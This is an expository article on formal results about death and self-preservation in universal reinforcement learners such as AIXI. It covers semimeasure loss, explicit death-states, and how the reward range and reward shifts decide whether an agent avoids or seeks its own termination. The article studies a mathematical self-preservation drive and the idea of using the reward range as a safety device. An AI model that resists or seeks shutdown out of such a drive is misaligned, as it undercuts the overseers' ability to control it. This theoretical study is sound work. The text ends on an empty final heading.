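# Death, survival and self-preservation in universal reinforcement learners

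## Universal agents and why their probabilities can add up to less than one

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. In 2000 Marcus Hutter described a very general agent and named it AIXI. AIXI assumes little more than that some computer program could reproduce its surroundings. It considers all such programs, giving shorter ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so researchers study it as a mathematical ideal and prove theorems about it.

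A universal agent such as AIXI might face environments that could destroy it. The probabilities AIXI assigns to what might happen next can add up to less than 1, and whether it would avoid or even seek its own destruction depends on this shortfall. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is just as natural to interpret it as ignorance.

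### Actions, percepts and value

At each step t, the agent picks an action aₜ and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. The history h is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. A policy π assigns an action to every history. An environment ν assigns a probability ν(e | h, a) to each possible next percept e, given the history h and the latest action a. Percepts never depend on future actions. Unless stated otherwise, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and there are finitely many actions and percepts.

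Much of the reinforcement learning literature assumes that the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action, and often also that the agent can recover from any mistake. The theory of universal agents, including *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), makes neither assumption. The next percept may depend on the entire history, and the agent can lose all future reward through a single wrong action.

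An endless stream of rewards may have no finite total, so the theory attaches a discount γₜ to each step and requires that all the discounts together have a finite sum. The discounts still to come at step t add up to

Γₜ = γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂ + …

The most common choice is geometric discounting, where γₜ is the t-th power of a fixed number below 1. If that number is 1/2, the discounts are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so Γ₁ = 1, Γ₂ = 1/2 and Γ₃ = 1/4.

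The value of a policy is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from now on if it follows that policy. In recursive form, with a the action that π gives after h and r the reward contained in e,

V(h) = (1/Γₜ) · Σₑ ν(e | h, a) · [γₜ r + Γₜ₊₁ V(h a e)].

For each possible next percept, take the reward it brings now and the value of the situation it leads to, weight the two by their discounts, and multiply by the percept's probability. Unfolding this rule step after step gives the summed form:

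V(h) = (1/Γₜ) · Σₖ γₖ · (expected reward at step k), for k = t, t+1, t+2, …

Here the expected reward at step k is the sum, over all percept sequences from step t to step k, of each sequence's probability times its last reward. Dividing by Γₜ keeps the scale fixed, so a reward of 1 at every step has value 1 for every t.

Martin and colleagues print a different Γₜ, which sums the past discounts, from step 1 to step t, instead of the future ones. This is almost certainly a slip, since Leike and their source for the value function both use the future sum. With the printed version and a discount of 1/2, the endless reward of 1 would be worth 2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second and 2/7 at the third. The slip doesn't affect their theorems, because at any one moment Γₜ is the same for every action open to the agent, so a wrong but positive Γₜ doesn't change how the actions rank.

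### Three agents

AIμ is the agent that knows the true environment μ from the start. It follows a policy with the highest value in μ.

AIξ does not know the true environment. It has a list of candidates and gives each candidate ν a positive weight w(ν), with all the weights adding up to at most 1. The weighted average of the candidates is the mixture ξ, and AIξ follows a policy with the highest value in ξ. As percepts come in, Bayes' rule changes the weights:

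new weight of ν = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h),

where ν(h) is the probability that ν gives to the percepts in h, given the actions in h, and ξ(h) is the same thing for the mixture. Suppose there are two candidates with weight 1/2 each, and that pulling a lever yields a reward with probability 0.9 in one and 0.3 in the other. The mixture gives a reward the probability 0.6. If the agent pulls the lever and the reward comes, the weights move to 0.75 and 0.25, and the mixture's probability for a second reward rises to 0.75. The value of any policy in ξ is likewise the average of its values in the candidates, with these updated weights.

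AIXI is the AIξ whose list contains every lower semicomputable environment. An environment is lower semicomputable if some program can produce estimates of its probabilities that never fall and that converge on the true values, even if there is no way to tell how close an estimate is. An algorithm can number all these environments. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the number of ν, and AIXI gives ν the weight 2 to the minus K(ν). If K(ν) is 10, the weight is 1/1024, and if it is 20, the weight is about a millionth. These lengths depend on the programming language, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a poorly chosen language can make AIXI behave very badly.

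### Programs that fall silent

AIXI's mixture goes back to a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It uses a universal computer that writes its output one symbol at a time and can never take a symbol back. Solomonoff's probability for a string x is the chance that the output starts with x when the computer's program is a sequence of fair coin flips. A given n-bit program comes up with probability 2 to the minus n, so short programs contribute the most. Hutter's version also lets the program read the agent's actions. Leike and Hutter note that this version and the weighted sum over environments are equivalent, although the two need not give identical numbers.

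Some of these programs print a few symbols and then no more, either because they halt or because they compute forever without further output. For example, a program could print two symbols, search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and print a third symbol only if it finds one. Knowing whether it will print the third symbol would settle Goldbach's conjecture. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. It is also undecidable whether a program will print another symbol. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that no algorithm can pick out the programs that compute proper probabilities, so any approximation of the mixture has to include the others too.

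The result is called a semimeasure, which gives each string x a probability ν(x) at least as large as the combined probabilities of its one-symbol extensions. An ordinary probability measure is the special case in which the two are always equal. Any difference between them is the probability that x appears and nothing follows it.

In theory, one can exclude every program whose output is finite, and *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) discusses a mixture that does so. A computer can approximate Solomonoff's original probabilities from below, and it can produce estimates of the next symbol's probability that eventually converge on the correct value. But for the mixture that excludes these programs, no algorithm can produce even convergent estimates.

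No mixture over these candidates can be free of gaps and still be approximable from below. Martin and colleagues mention this briefly and attribute it to the halting problem, but a short argument by contradiction proves it. Suppose such a mixture existed for strings of 0s and 1s. The probabilities of 0 and 1 would add up to exactly 1, so a rising estimate for 0 would give a falling estimate for 1, and a program could use the two kinds of estimate to compute the mixture to any precision. At each step, the program could then print a symbol to which the mixture gives a probability below two thirds. The mixture's probability for the whole output would shrink by more than a third at every step, towards zero. But the program is itself one of the candidates, with a fixed positive weight, so the mixture can never give its output a probability smaller than that weight, which is a contradiction.

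The gaps are thus a by-product of computability and were not meant to represent anything. Leike and Hutter call the use of semimeasures "primarily a technical trick".

### Semimeasure loss and normalisation

The semimeasure loss after a history h and an action a is the amount by which the next-step probabilities fall short of 1:

L(h, a) = 1 − Σₑ ν(e | h, a).

A mixture of three programs shows how it arises. To keep the arithmetic short, the programs ignore actions and print only 0s and 1s.

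| Program | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1/2 | 1, 1, 1, 1, … |
| Switch | 1/4 | 1, 0, 0, 0, … |
| Mute | 1/4 | 1, then nothing |

All three begin with 1, so the first symbol is certain and there is no loss. For the second symbol, Steady contributes 1/2 to the probability of another 1, and Switch contributes 1/4 to the probability of a 0. Mute contributes to neither. The two probabilities add up to 3/4, so the loss is 1/4.

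Normalisation closes the gap by rescaling. At each step one divides the probability of every possible next symbol by their sum. Here that means dividing 1/2 and 1/4 by 3/4, which gives 2/3 for a 1 and 1/3 for a 0. The 1 remains twice as probable as the 0, and the total is now 1. In general, the normalised probability of a string x followed by a symbol s is

ν_norm(xs) = ν_norm(x) · ν(xs) / Σ_b ν(xb),

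where b runs over all possible next symbols and the empty string gets probability 1.

Normalising never lowers the probability of any string, which Leike proves one symbol at a time. The empty string has normalised probability 1, so its probability has not fallen. If the normalised probability of x is at least ν(x), then for any next symbol s, the normalised probability of xs is at least ν(x) · ν(xs) / Σ_b ν(xb). Because ν is a semimeasure, the sum is at most ν(x), so this bound is at least ν(xs).

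Under normalisation, a program that will fall silent still influences the probabilities until it does, whereas deleting it at the outset would remove that influence from the first step. A small change to the example shows the difference. If we replace Switch with a program Zeros, also of weight 1/4, that prints 0 from the start, the first symbol is 1 with probability 3/4, to which Mute contributes, and 0 with probability 1/4. If a 1 appears, Bayes' rule gives Steady the weight 2/3 and Mute 1/3, so the loss at the next step is 1/3. Normalisation raises the probability of a second 1 from 2/3 to 1 and leaves the first-step probability at 3/4. If we had instead deleted Mute at the outset and shared out its weight in proportion, Steady would have started with weight 2/3 and Zeros with 1/3, and the first symbol would have been 1 with probability 2/3.

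The papers define loss differently. Wyeth and Hutter define the loss at a string x as ν(x) − Σ_b ν(xb). For the string "1" in the same example, this is 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4, the probability at the start that the output will be a single 1 and nothing else. Martin and colleagues divide this difference by ν(x) to get the probability that the output stops once x has appeared, which for "1" is (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. In what follows, "loss" means this conditional probability.

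Normalisation has two drawbacks. First, if ν assigns probability zero to every possible next symbol, the formula becomes 0 divided by 0, which has no value without an extra convention. This can happen with a single environment but never with the universal mixture, because for every possible continuation there is a program that prints it. Second, Leike and Hutter report that the normalised version of Solomonoff's mixture can no longer be approximated from below, although a computer can still produce guesses that converge on it. AIXI in its standard form uses the mixture without normalisation, so the probabilities it uses to compute values still add up to less than one.

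### What the loss does to a value

A small environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous" shows the effect. The agent has two actions. Action 1 brings a reward of 1, and the interaction always continues. Action 2 brings a reward of 2, but each time there is a probability of 1/2 that the environment returns no percept and the interaction ends. (The reward of 2 exceeds the usual limit of 1, but this only rescales the numbers.) The discounts are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

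An agent that always takes action 1 has the value 1. For an agent that always takes action 2, the percept of step t arrives with probability 2 to the minus t, so the summed form gives

2 · (1/2 · 1/2 + 1/4 · 1/4 + 1/8 · 1/8 + …) = 2 · 1/3 = 2/3.

The recursive form gives the same value. The situation is the same at every step, so V = 1/2 · (1/2 · 2 + 1/2 · V), which gives V = 2/3. Without any loss of probability, always taking action 2 would be worth 2. The difference comes entirely from the missing branches, which add nothing to the sum.

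Hutter's 2005 book on universal artificial intelligence defines the infinite-horizon value differently. It fixes a distant step m, adds up the rewards of only those histories that reach m, and then lets m grow without limit. This value equals the recursive one if the environment is a probability measure. Otherwise, it leaves out any rewards that an agent collects before an ending, so always taking action 2 in the perilous environment has the value 0. In an example by Leike and Hutter, one action brings a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and the other brings a tiny reward ε, followed by zeros forever. An agent that maximises the older value takes ε, however small it is, because only that history continues without end, while an agent that maximises the recursive value takes the 1. Martin and colleagues use the recursive value, under which a reward counts once the agent has received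 it, whatever happens afterwards.

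## Two definitions of death and why they agree

An agent that sees only percepts could die in two ways. The percepts could stop, or they could go on but never change again, whatever the agent does. Martin and colleagues turn each into a definition of death and prove that a value-maximising agent has no reason to treat them differently.

### Death as a missing percept

After the first step, a policy acts on a history that ends with a percept. If the environment returns no percept, the policy has no input, so the agent takes no further action. Martin and colleagues call this semimeasure-death. Its probability after a history h and an action a is the semimeasure loss L(h, a).

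The risk of death can vary from step to step in any way. To build an environment with a chosen death probability at each step, we can start with one that has no loss and multiply the probability of every percept at each step by 1 minus that step's death probability. For death probabilities of 10%, 50% and 0%, the factors are 0.9, 0.5 and 1, and the losses are 0.1, 0.5 and 0. There are infinitely many loss-free environments to start from, so infinitely many semimeasures fit any given sequence of death probabilities.

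This definition doesn't refer to a body or a machine. In the slides for their 2016 conference talk, Martin and colleagues say they define death from the agent's point of view because it is hard to define objectively even for biological organisms, and because they want to know how an agent would reason about its own death.

The missing probability can also come from the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, allows the probabilities of a policy's actions to add up to less than 1. The shortfall represents the agent failing to act and ceasing to exist, while a shortfall in the environment's probabilities represents a world that may end. If the agent acts with probability 0.9 and the environment then returns a percept with probability 0.9, a full cycle has probability 0.81, and the remaining 0.19 is the chance of death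 from either cause. In the model of Martin and colleagues, the policy always gives an action, so only the environment can end the interaction.

### Death as a state with no exit

In a simple reinforcement learning problem with a fixed list of states, one can model death as a state in which every action leads back to the same state. Universal agents have histories instead of states, so Martin and colleagues define the death-state through a death-percept d, which consists of a fixed observation and a fixed reward, the death-reward. The agent is in the death-state at step t if d has probability 1 at step t and every later step, whatever the agent does. It dies at step t if it is in the death-state at that step but was not in it one step before.

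The observation in d is irrelevant because no action can change anything any more. The death-reward r_d matters a great deal because the agent receives it at every remaining step. The value of being dead is therefore exactly r_d after dividing by the sum of the remaining discounts.

Under the literal definition, some deaths come one step late. Suppose d has a 10% probability at step t and appears. Because d was not certain, the agent was not in the death-state at step t, so it formally dies at step t + 1. This delay does not affect values.

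An environment can have both a death-state and semimeasure loss. For example, the agent might receive d with probability 5% and nothing with probability 5%. By the equivalence theorem, the agent does not have to weigh these two apparent kinds of death against each other when the death-reward is 0.

### Building the equivalent environment

For any environment μ, Martin and colleagues construct a partner μ′ that has a death-state and no loss:

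1. Add a new percept d, which μ never produces, and give it the reward 0.
2. As long as d has not appeared, give every ordinary percept the probability it has in μ.
3. Give d the probability that μ leaves over, which is L(h, a).
4. Once d has appeared, give it probability 1 at every later step.

Before d appears, the ordinary percepts have total probability 1 − L(h, a) and d has probability L(h, a), so the probabilities sum to 1. After d appears, every later percept is d with probability 1. The partner μ′ is therefore a proper probability measure, and semimeasure-death cannot happen in it.

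The percept d must be one that μ never produces, because otherwise rule 4 would make every ordinary appearance of d a death. The policy also needs some action for histories that contain d, but any action will do.

The theorem states that every policy has the same value in μ and in μ′, after any history without d. To prove it, write the value in μ′ in its summed form, where each percept sequence contributes its probability times its discounted last reward. There are three possibilities for a sequence:

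- It does not contain d. Rule 2 gives each of its percepts the same probability in both environments, so its contribution is the same as in μ.
- It ends with d. Its last reward is 0, so it contributes nothing.
- It contains d but ends with an ordinary percept. Rule 4 gives it probability 0, so it contributes nothing.

What remains is the sum for μ, which completes the proof.

The printed proof uses μ for the probability of sequences that end with d, although μ assigns probabilities only to ordinary percepts. This slip is harmless because the reward of 0 makes these terms zero.

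The argument holds for any bounded rewards, positive or negative. The bound is needed so that the sums converge. The argument also holds for any environment, including the mixture ξ that AIXI uses, so AIXI ranks its policies exactly as it would if ξ contained an explicit death-state with reward 0.

The recursive form shows what any other death-reward would do. If d brings the reward r_d, the value in μ′ is

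V(h) = (1/Γₜ) · Σₑ μ(e | h, a) · [γₜ r + Γₜ₊₁ V(h a e)] + L(h, a) · r_d,

where e runs over the ordinary percepts. The formula for μ lacks the last term, and leaving it out is the same as setting r_d to 0. Nobody wrote that number into the environment.

### An example with a 10% risk

Suppose every percept brings a reward of 1, and the agent has a 10% chance of dying before each percept, including the first. The discounts are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

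With semimeasure-death, the percept of step k arrives with probability 0.9 to the power k. The value is

0.9 · 1/2 + 0.81 · 1/4 + 0.729 · 1/8 + … = 0.45 + 0.45² + 0.45³ + … = 0.45/0.55 = 9/11,

or about 0.82.

With a death-state, the probabilities always add up to 1, so we can consider every possible lifetime. An agent that receives n percepts and then d forever collects the first n discounts, which add up to 1 − 1/2ⁿ.

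| Percepts before death | Probability | Discounted reward | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 1/2 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 3/4 | 0.061 |
| 3 | 0.073 | 7/8 | 0.064 |
| n | 0.1 · 0.9ⁿ | 1 − 1/2ⁿ | 0.1 · (0.9ⁿ − 0.45ⁿ) |

The products add up to 0.1/0.1 − 0.1/0.55 = 1 − 2/11 = 9/11 again.

The missing 2/11 is the discounted share of time the agent can expect to spend dead. With a death-reward of r_d, the value in μ′ would be 9/11 + 2/11 · r_d. A death-reward of 1/2 would raise it to 10/11. If the death-reward were 1, the same as the reward for living, the value would be 1 and the agent would lose nothing by dying.

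The table also illustrates Wyeth and Hutter's theorem that every semimeasure corresponds to exactly one probability measure over finite and infinite histories together, if we read the loss as the chance that the history stops. A finite history is then a complete life, and its probability is the unconditional loss at that point. The death-state only adds an infinite sequence of zeros to the end of each finished life.

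The equality fails under Hutter's older definition of value, which ignores histories that end. In the example, the chance of surviving for ever in μ is 0, so the older value is 0 in μ, but it is still 9/11 in μ′, where every history goes on for ever. The older definition remains in use. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* cites a 2024 textbook by Hutter and colleagues that contains it.

### The zero that nobody wrote down

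Martin and colleagues conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without representing it explicitly. It only needs a model whose probabilities sum to less than 1. Anyone who inspects the model to learn the agent's attitude to death may therefore find no symbol for death in it.

A semimeasure can describe endings that no program could signal. Suppose the agent spells out a computer program through its actions, and the next percept arrives only when that program halts. This environment is lower semicomputable, because one can run the program and raise the percept's probability from 0 to 1 if it halts. In the partner environment, d must appear exactly when the program never halts. Approximating the probability of d from below would let one recognise every program that runs forever, which Turing's theorem rules out. AIXI's list of candidates therefore contains the environment but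 not its partner. The theorem that the two definitions agree still holds for this pair, but some candidates on AIXI's list have partners outside it.

Martin and colleagues also take the agreement between the two definitions as a sign that they capture something fundamental about death. This is less convincing, because they chose the death-reward of 0 so that the values would match, and any other number breaks the match wherever there is a risk of death. The theorem shows that a sum of rewards is the same whether it ends or continues with terms that are all 0.

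The choice of 0 matters because whether an agent avoids or seeks death depends on how its other rewards compare with 0. Ordinary reinforcement learning implicitly makes the same choice in the many tasks that are divided into episodes. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) reports that standard practice sets the value after an episode ends to 0, on the grounds that there is no information about it. The paper argues that 0 is still an assumption about what comes next, and that it is wrong if, for example, every reward in the task is positive.

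The mistake is common in imitation learning, where a program infers rewards from an expert's behaviour. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tests for such programs, includes one for this bias. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) proposes a remedy that amounts to an explicit death-state. Its algorithm marks the state after an episode ends with an extra indicator and learns a reward for it from the expert's demonstrations, as for any other state. In the terms used here, it estimates r_d from data instead of assuming it is 0. Universal agents have no expert to learn from, so r_d stays at 0 unless a designer adds a death-state.

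### Pauses, erased memories and copies

Unlike everyday ideas of death, the formal definitions don't involve bodies, memories or identity, and some cases that look like death to an observer don't count as death under them.

Suppose somebody switches a machine off for a year and then restarts it with its memory intact. Steps in the formal model count percepts, not seconds, so a percept that arrives after a year is still the next percept. There is no loss, and the pause doesn't lower the value, because discounts apply to steps. The loss depends on whether the machine will ever run again. If the chance of a restart is 30%, the next percept has probability 0.3 and the loss is 0.7.

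A pause can also take up steps. Suppose the agent receives three blank percepts with reward 0 and then a reward of 1 at every step. With the usual discounts the value is 1/8, while death at the first step would have value 0. The pause is not a death-state, because a death-state must last forever. But during the pause, it may be impossible to tell from the percepts alone whether it will end, because that depends on the probabilities of later steps.

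Erased memory is harder to classify because the definitions of death apply only after we choose how to describe what happened. AIXI's policy always takes the full history as input, so the model contains no memory to erase. If a real machine loses its memory but keeps receiving percepts, we can say that the old history continues and the agent is alive, although the formal policy still uses a past that the machine has lost. We can also say that the old agent has died and a new one has started with an empty history. If the machine earns a reward of 1 at every later step, the value of what follows is 1 under the first description and 0 under the second.

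In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) change the model so that the environment can alter the agent's memory, because a real agent's memory is part of its environment. They show that under this model, only a policy with truly random actions can be optimal in certain environments.

Copies raise the same question about which history continues. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a device that scans a traveller's body while taking it apart and builds an exact replica on Mars. Some people think the traveller has arrived, and others think the traveller is dead and the replica is somebody else. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) discusses the case with tools related to Solomonoff's, and predicts that it will matter in practice once intelligent programs can move across the internet. Under the definitions of Martin and colleagues,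 the answer depends on whether the replica's percepts extend the traveller's history, with a loss of 0 if they do and 1 if they don't.

The model cannot represent a case where both the original and the copy survive, because a history can have only one next percept. Treating the next percept as a fair draw between the two would add an assumption about identity that nothing in the theory supports. Under that assumption, if one earned a reward of 1 at every step and the other 0, the value would be 1/2.

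This is a practical issue for current AI systems. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on identity and legal liability, notes that someone can copy an AI agent's weights (the numbers that training produces) alone, with its instructions, or with the whole conversation so far as well. In terms of universal agents, a copy that includes the conversation could continue the old history, while a copy of the weights alone would start without it. The paper also raises, but does not solve, the problem of which of two copies counts as the original.

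### Alive with nothing to gain

An agent can also survive without ever receiving another reward. Four possible futures show where the definitions differ. In each, the agent's actions do not affect the outcome.

| What follows | Semimeasure-death in μ | Death-state in μ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No percept ever again | yes | no | 0 |
| The same percept for ever, with reward 0 | no | yes | 0 |
| Changing percepts for ever, all with reward 0 | no | no | 0 |
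| The same percept for ever, with reward 1 | no | yes | 1 |

The second row could describe an agent locked forever in a dark, silent room. The agent still receives percepts and chooses actions, but its state meets the definition of a death-state, which allows the death-percept to be one that a living agent could receive. Only the construction of μ′ rules this out. The last row is even stranger, because an endless, unchanging paradise counts as a death-state with a death-reward of 1.

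The loss in the first column separates the agent that receives nothing from the three that receive something, but the value is 0 in three of the four rows. A reward maximiser would be indifferent between the futures in those three rows, even though it receives new observations forever in one and dies in another. It could prefer one of them only if its preferences depended on more than the sum of its rewards. Wyeth and Hutter allow for this with utility functions that assign a number to each whole history, whether or not the history ends.

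Some differences in how the percepts stop affect neither the probabilities nor the value. The loss is 1 whether the agent's machine burned, someone cut its sensor cable or the whole world ended. AIXI's own hardware appears nowhere in the definitions, so whether its candidate environments include anything that amounts to a burning machine is a separate question.

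## How the reward range decides whether an agent avoids or seeks death

An agent receives no reward after death, so one that maximises the recursive value assigns death a value of exactly 0. Whether that is a bad outcome or a good one depends on the value of its other options. Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about this for AIμ, which knows its environment from the start, so mistaken beliefs about danger cannot explain its behaviour.

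### Certain death when all rewards have the same sign

Let V(h, a) be the value of taking action a after history h and following the best policy from then on. Suppose an action a′ has loss L(h, a′) = 1, so that no percept can follow it. The probabilities of the possible next percepts are non-negative and add up to 0, so each one is 0. Every term in the recursive formula for V(h, a′) has one of these probabilities as a factor, so V(h, a′) = 0. This is Lemma 6 in the paper, and it holds for any bounded rewards.

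By Theorem 7, if rewards are never negative and at least one action after h has a nonzero value, AIμ will not take an action that leads to certain death at that step. A sum of non-negative rewards cannot be negative, so the nonzero value must be positive. A fatal action has value 0 by Lemma 6, and AIμ takes an action with the highest value, so it does not take a fatal one.

The assumption rules out ties. If every action leads to zero reward forever, dying and living have the same value, and AIμ might do either. Martin and colleagues exclude these cases because they contain no interesting decision.

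Theorem 8 deals with rewards that are all below 0. If at least one action leads to certain death, AIμ takes such an action. To see why, consider any action with a loss below 1. At least one percept can follow it, that percept brings a negative reward, and no later reward can make up for it because the later ones are negative too. The action's value is therefore below 0, while a fatal action has the value 0. (The argument also needs a positive discount at the current step, which geometric discounting always provides.)

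The paper's introduction describes this result as holding for rewards between −1 and 0. That range includes 0, which the theorem doesn't quite cover. If some harmless action brings a reward of 0 at every step, it ties with death, and AIμ may choose to live. The assumption that one action has a non-zero value doesn't rule this out, because a different action could have a negative value. With 0 allowed, one can only conclude that death is among the best actions.

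### Dangers that are uncertain or delayed

Both theorems concern an action after which no percept can arrive. Most dangers are less absolute. To deal with them, let W be the value an action would have if the next percept were certain to arrive and the possible percepts kept their relative probabilities. Then

V(h, a) = (1 − L(h, a)) · W.

Any risk of death moves the value towards 0, lowering it if W is positive and raising it if W is negative.

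Under non-negative rewards, AIμ can therefore take very large risks of death. Suppose one action is safe and brings a reward of 0.1 at every step, so its value is 0.1. Another action kills the agent at once with probability 80%, but brings a reward of 1 at every step if the agent survives. Its value is 0.2 · 1 = 0.2, so AIμ takes it, and would do so at any risk of death below 90%. Yet AIμ would still prefer even the smallest chance of a single tiny reward to certain death.

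AIμ may also choose an action that leads to certain death. With the discounts 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, an action that brings a reward of 1 now and certain death at the next step has value 1/2. If the alternative is a reward of 0.4 at every step forever, which has value 0.4, AIμ takes the 1 and dies. Theorem 7 doesn't apply to the first step because death is not immediate, or to the second because every action there has value 0, which violates the theorem's assumption.

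Death-seeking has similar limits. An agent might lose 0.2 at every step and be able to end the interaction only by losing 1 in a single step. Staying is worth −0.2 and leaving is worth −1/2, so the agent stays, although all its rewards are negative. It would leave if it lost 0.6 at each ordinary step. But if two actions differ only in their risk of death, an agent with only negative rewards ahead takes the more dangerous one.

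### Rewards of both signs

When some rewards are positive and others negative, Lemma 6 says how AIμ chooses whenever certain death is available. AIμ compares the value of the best action that isn't certain death with 0. If the value is above 0, AIμ takes that action. If it is below 0, AIμ chooses death, and if it is exactly 0, either choice is optimal. Theorems 7 and 8 cover the cases in which the sign of the rewards alone determines the choice.

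When rewards can be positive or negative, the discounts can decide whether an agent seeks or avoids death. Suppose an agent that stays alive receives a reward of −1 at the first step and 0.5 at every later step. With the discounts 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, continuing is worth −1/2 + 1/2 · 0.5 = −0.25, so the agent would rather die. If the discounts are the powers of 0.9 instead, the first step counts for only a tenth of the total, and continuing is worth −0.1 + 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.35, so this more patient agent would rather live, although the rewards are the same.

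### Scaling rewards and shifting them

In an environment without loss, the choice of reward scale does not affect the ranking of policies. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every value by that number, and adding a constant c to every reward raises every value by c.

Scaling remains harmless when there is a risk of death. Every value, including the 0 for certain death, gets multiplied by the same number, and no value changes its sign. A shift is another matter, because an agent collects the constant only while it is alive. Let S be the discounted share of time that the agent can expect to spend alive under a given policy:

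S = (1/Γₜ) · Σₖ γₖ · (probability that the percept of step k arrives), for k = t, t+1, t+2, …

Each percept that arrives now brings c more than before, so the value of the policy changes from V to

V + c · S.

S is 1 for a policy with no risk of death and 0 for certain death. In the example with a 10% risk of dying before each percept, S was 9/11. A positive c therefore acts as a bonus for being alive, and a negative c as a penalty. If two policies have different S, a large enough bonus favours the one with more time alive, and a large enough penalty favours the one with less.

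The formula also says exactly when a shift changes the agent's choice. If a safer policy has the value V₁ and the share S₁, and a riskier one has V₂ and the smaller share S₂, the agent prefers the safer policy as long as

c > (V₂ − V₁) / (S₁ − S₂).

### The perilous environment

The "perilous" environment of Wyeth and Hutter is a convenient test case. Its action 1 safely brings 1, while action 2 brings 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. With the usual discounts, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. The shares of time alive are 1 for the first policy and 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3 for the second. (Under the pessimistic value that Wyeth and Hutter also consider, always taking action 2 comes out higher than 2/3.)

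If c is added to both rewards, always taking action 1 is worth 1 + c and always taking action 2 is worth (2 + c)/3. The safe policy, always taking action 1, is better if 1 + c > (2 + c)/3, which simplifies to c > −1/2.

| c | Reward of action 1 | Reward of action 2 | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | action 1 |
| −0.25 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.58 | action 1 |
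| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | equal |
| −0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.42 | action 2 |
| −3 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −0.33 | action 2 |

No policy that switches between the actions does better. If the agent plans to take action 1 for ever, one detour to action 2 is worth (2 + c)/4 + (1 + c)/4, which exceeds 1 + c only if c is below −1/2. The threshold is therefore the same for a single risky step.

When c is between −1 and −1/2, both rewards are still positive, but the agent still risks its life at every step because a negative c increases the ratio between them. Always taking action 2 is worth a third of its reward, so the agent takes the risk when that reward is more than three times the safe one. The original rewards have a ratio of 2 to 1, and subtracting 0.75 from both makes it 5 to 1.

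Theorem 7 does not rule this out, since neither action leads to certain death. With c = −0.75, the agent accepts the danger of action 2 for the larger reward but does not seek death, since its value would rise if action 2 were less dangerous. The chance of dying becomes attractive in itself only when c falls below −2 and action 2 also brings a negative reward.

Martin and colleagues write that the reward range in a certain sense sets the strength of a universal agent's drive to preserve itself, and they suggest that it might serve as a safety device. But the range alone is not enough to predict what the agent will do. In the table, rewards of 0.25 and 1.25 lead to the opposite choice from rewards of 1 and 2, although all four are positive.

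The threshold also depends on how patient the agent is. If the discounts are the powers of a number β, the share of time alive under action 2 is (1 − β)/(2 − β), and the same calculation gives a threshold of c = −β. An agent with β = 0.9 takes the safe action until the safe reward has dropped from 1 to 0.1, when the risky reward is eleven times as large. With β = 0.99, the safe reward can fall to 0.01 before the agent switches. An impatient agent loses little by dying, so it switches after a much smaller drop.

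A similar trade-off appears in models of agents that can go bankrupt. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) studies agents that must keep a budget above zero and splits their value into two parts. The first is the immediate reward, cut off at the point of bankruptcy so the agent doesn't bear the full loss. The second is the future reward, summed only over outcomes in which the budget is still positive. The agent has to weigh the short-term gain from a gamble with capped losses against safer choices that keep it going. In the perilous environment, the corresponding parts of action 2's value are (2 + c)/4 for the current step and a quarter of the later value for survival.

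### Giving death a reward that moves with the others

The reversal disappears if the environment has an explicit death-state and its reward shifts along with the rest. With a death-reward r_d, the value of a policy is V + (1 − S) · r_d, since the agent expects to spend the share 1 − S of its time dead. After adding c to every reward, including r_d, the value becomes

V + c · S + (1 − S) · (r_d + c) = V + (1 − S) · r_d + c.

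Every policy's value changes by exactly c, so the ranking of policies cannot change. In the perilous environment with r_d = 0 at the start, the safe policy of always taking action 1 is worth 1 + c, and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 + c. The difference is 1/3 for any c. At c = −0.75, for example, the two values are 0.25 and about −0.08.

One can also change r_d and leave the ordinary rewards alone. The value V + (1 − S) · r_d equals (V − r_d · S) + r_d, so raising the death-reward changes the ranking of actions in the same way as subtracting the same amount from every reward the agent receives while alive. In the perilous environment, any death-reward above 1/2 makes action 2 the better choice. Theorems 7 and 8 therefore don't depend on the threshold being zero. With an explicit death-reward, the agent seeks immediate and certain death if all other rewards are below r_d. It avoids such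 a death if none of them is below r_d and some action has a value different from r_d.

Martin and colleagues attribute the reversal purely to the agent's model being a semimeasure, but their own construction suggests that the cause is an outcome whose reward stays fixed while the others move. The partner environment μ′ is a proper probability measure, and every policy has the same value in it as in μ as long as the death-reward r_d is 0. If a designer shifts the ordinary rewards but forgets to shift r_d, the agent in μ′ switches between avoiding and seeking death at exactly the same threshold as in μ. A semimeasure makes this mistake hard to avoid because it contains no death-reward to adjust.

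### Terminal states in ordinary reinforcement learning

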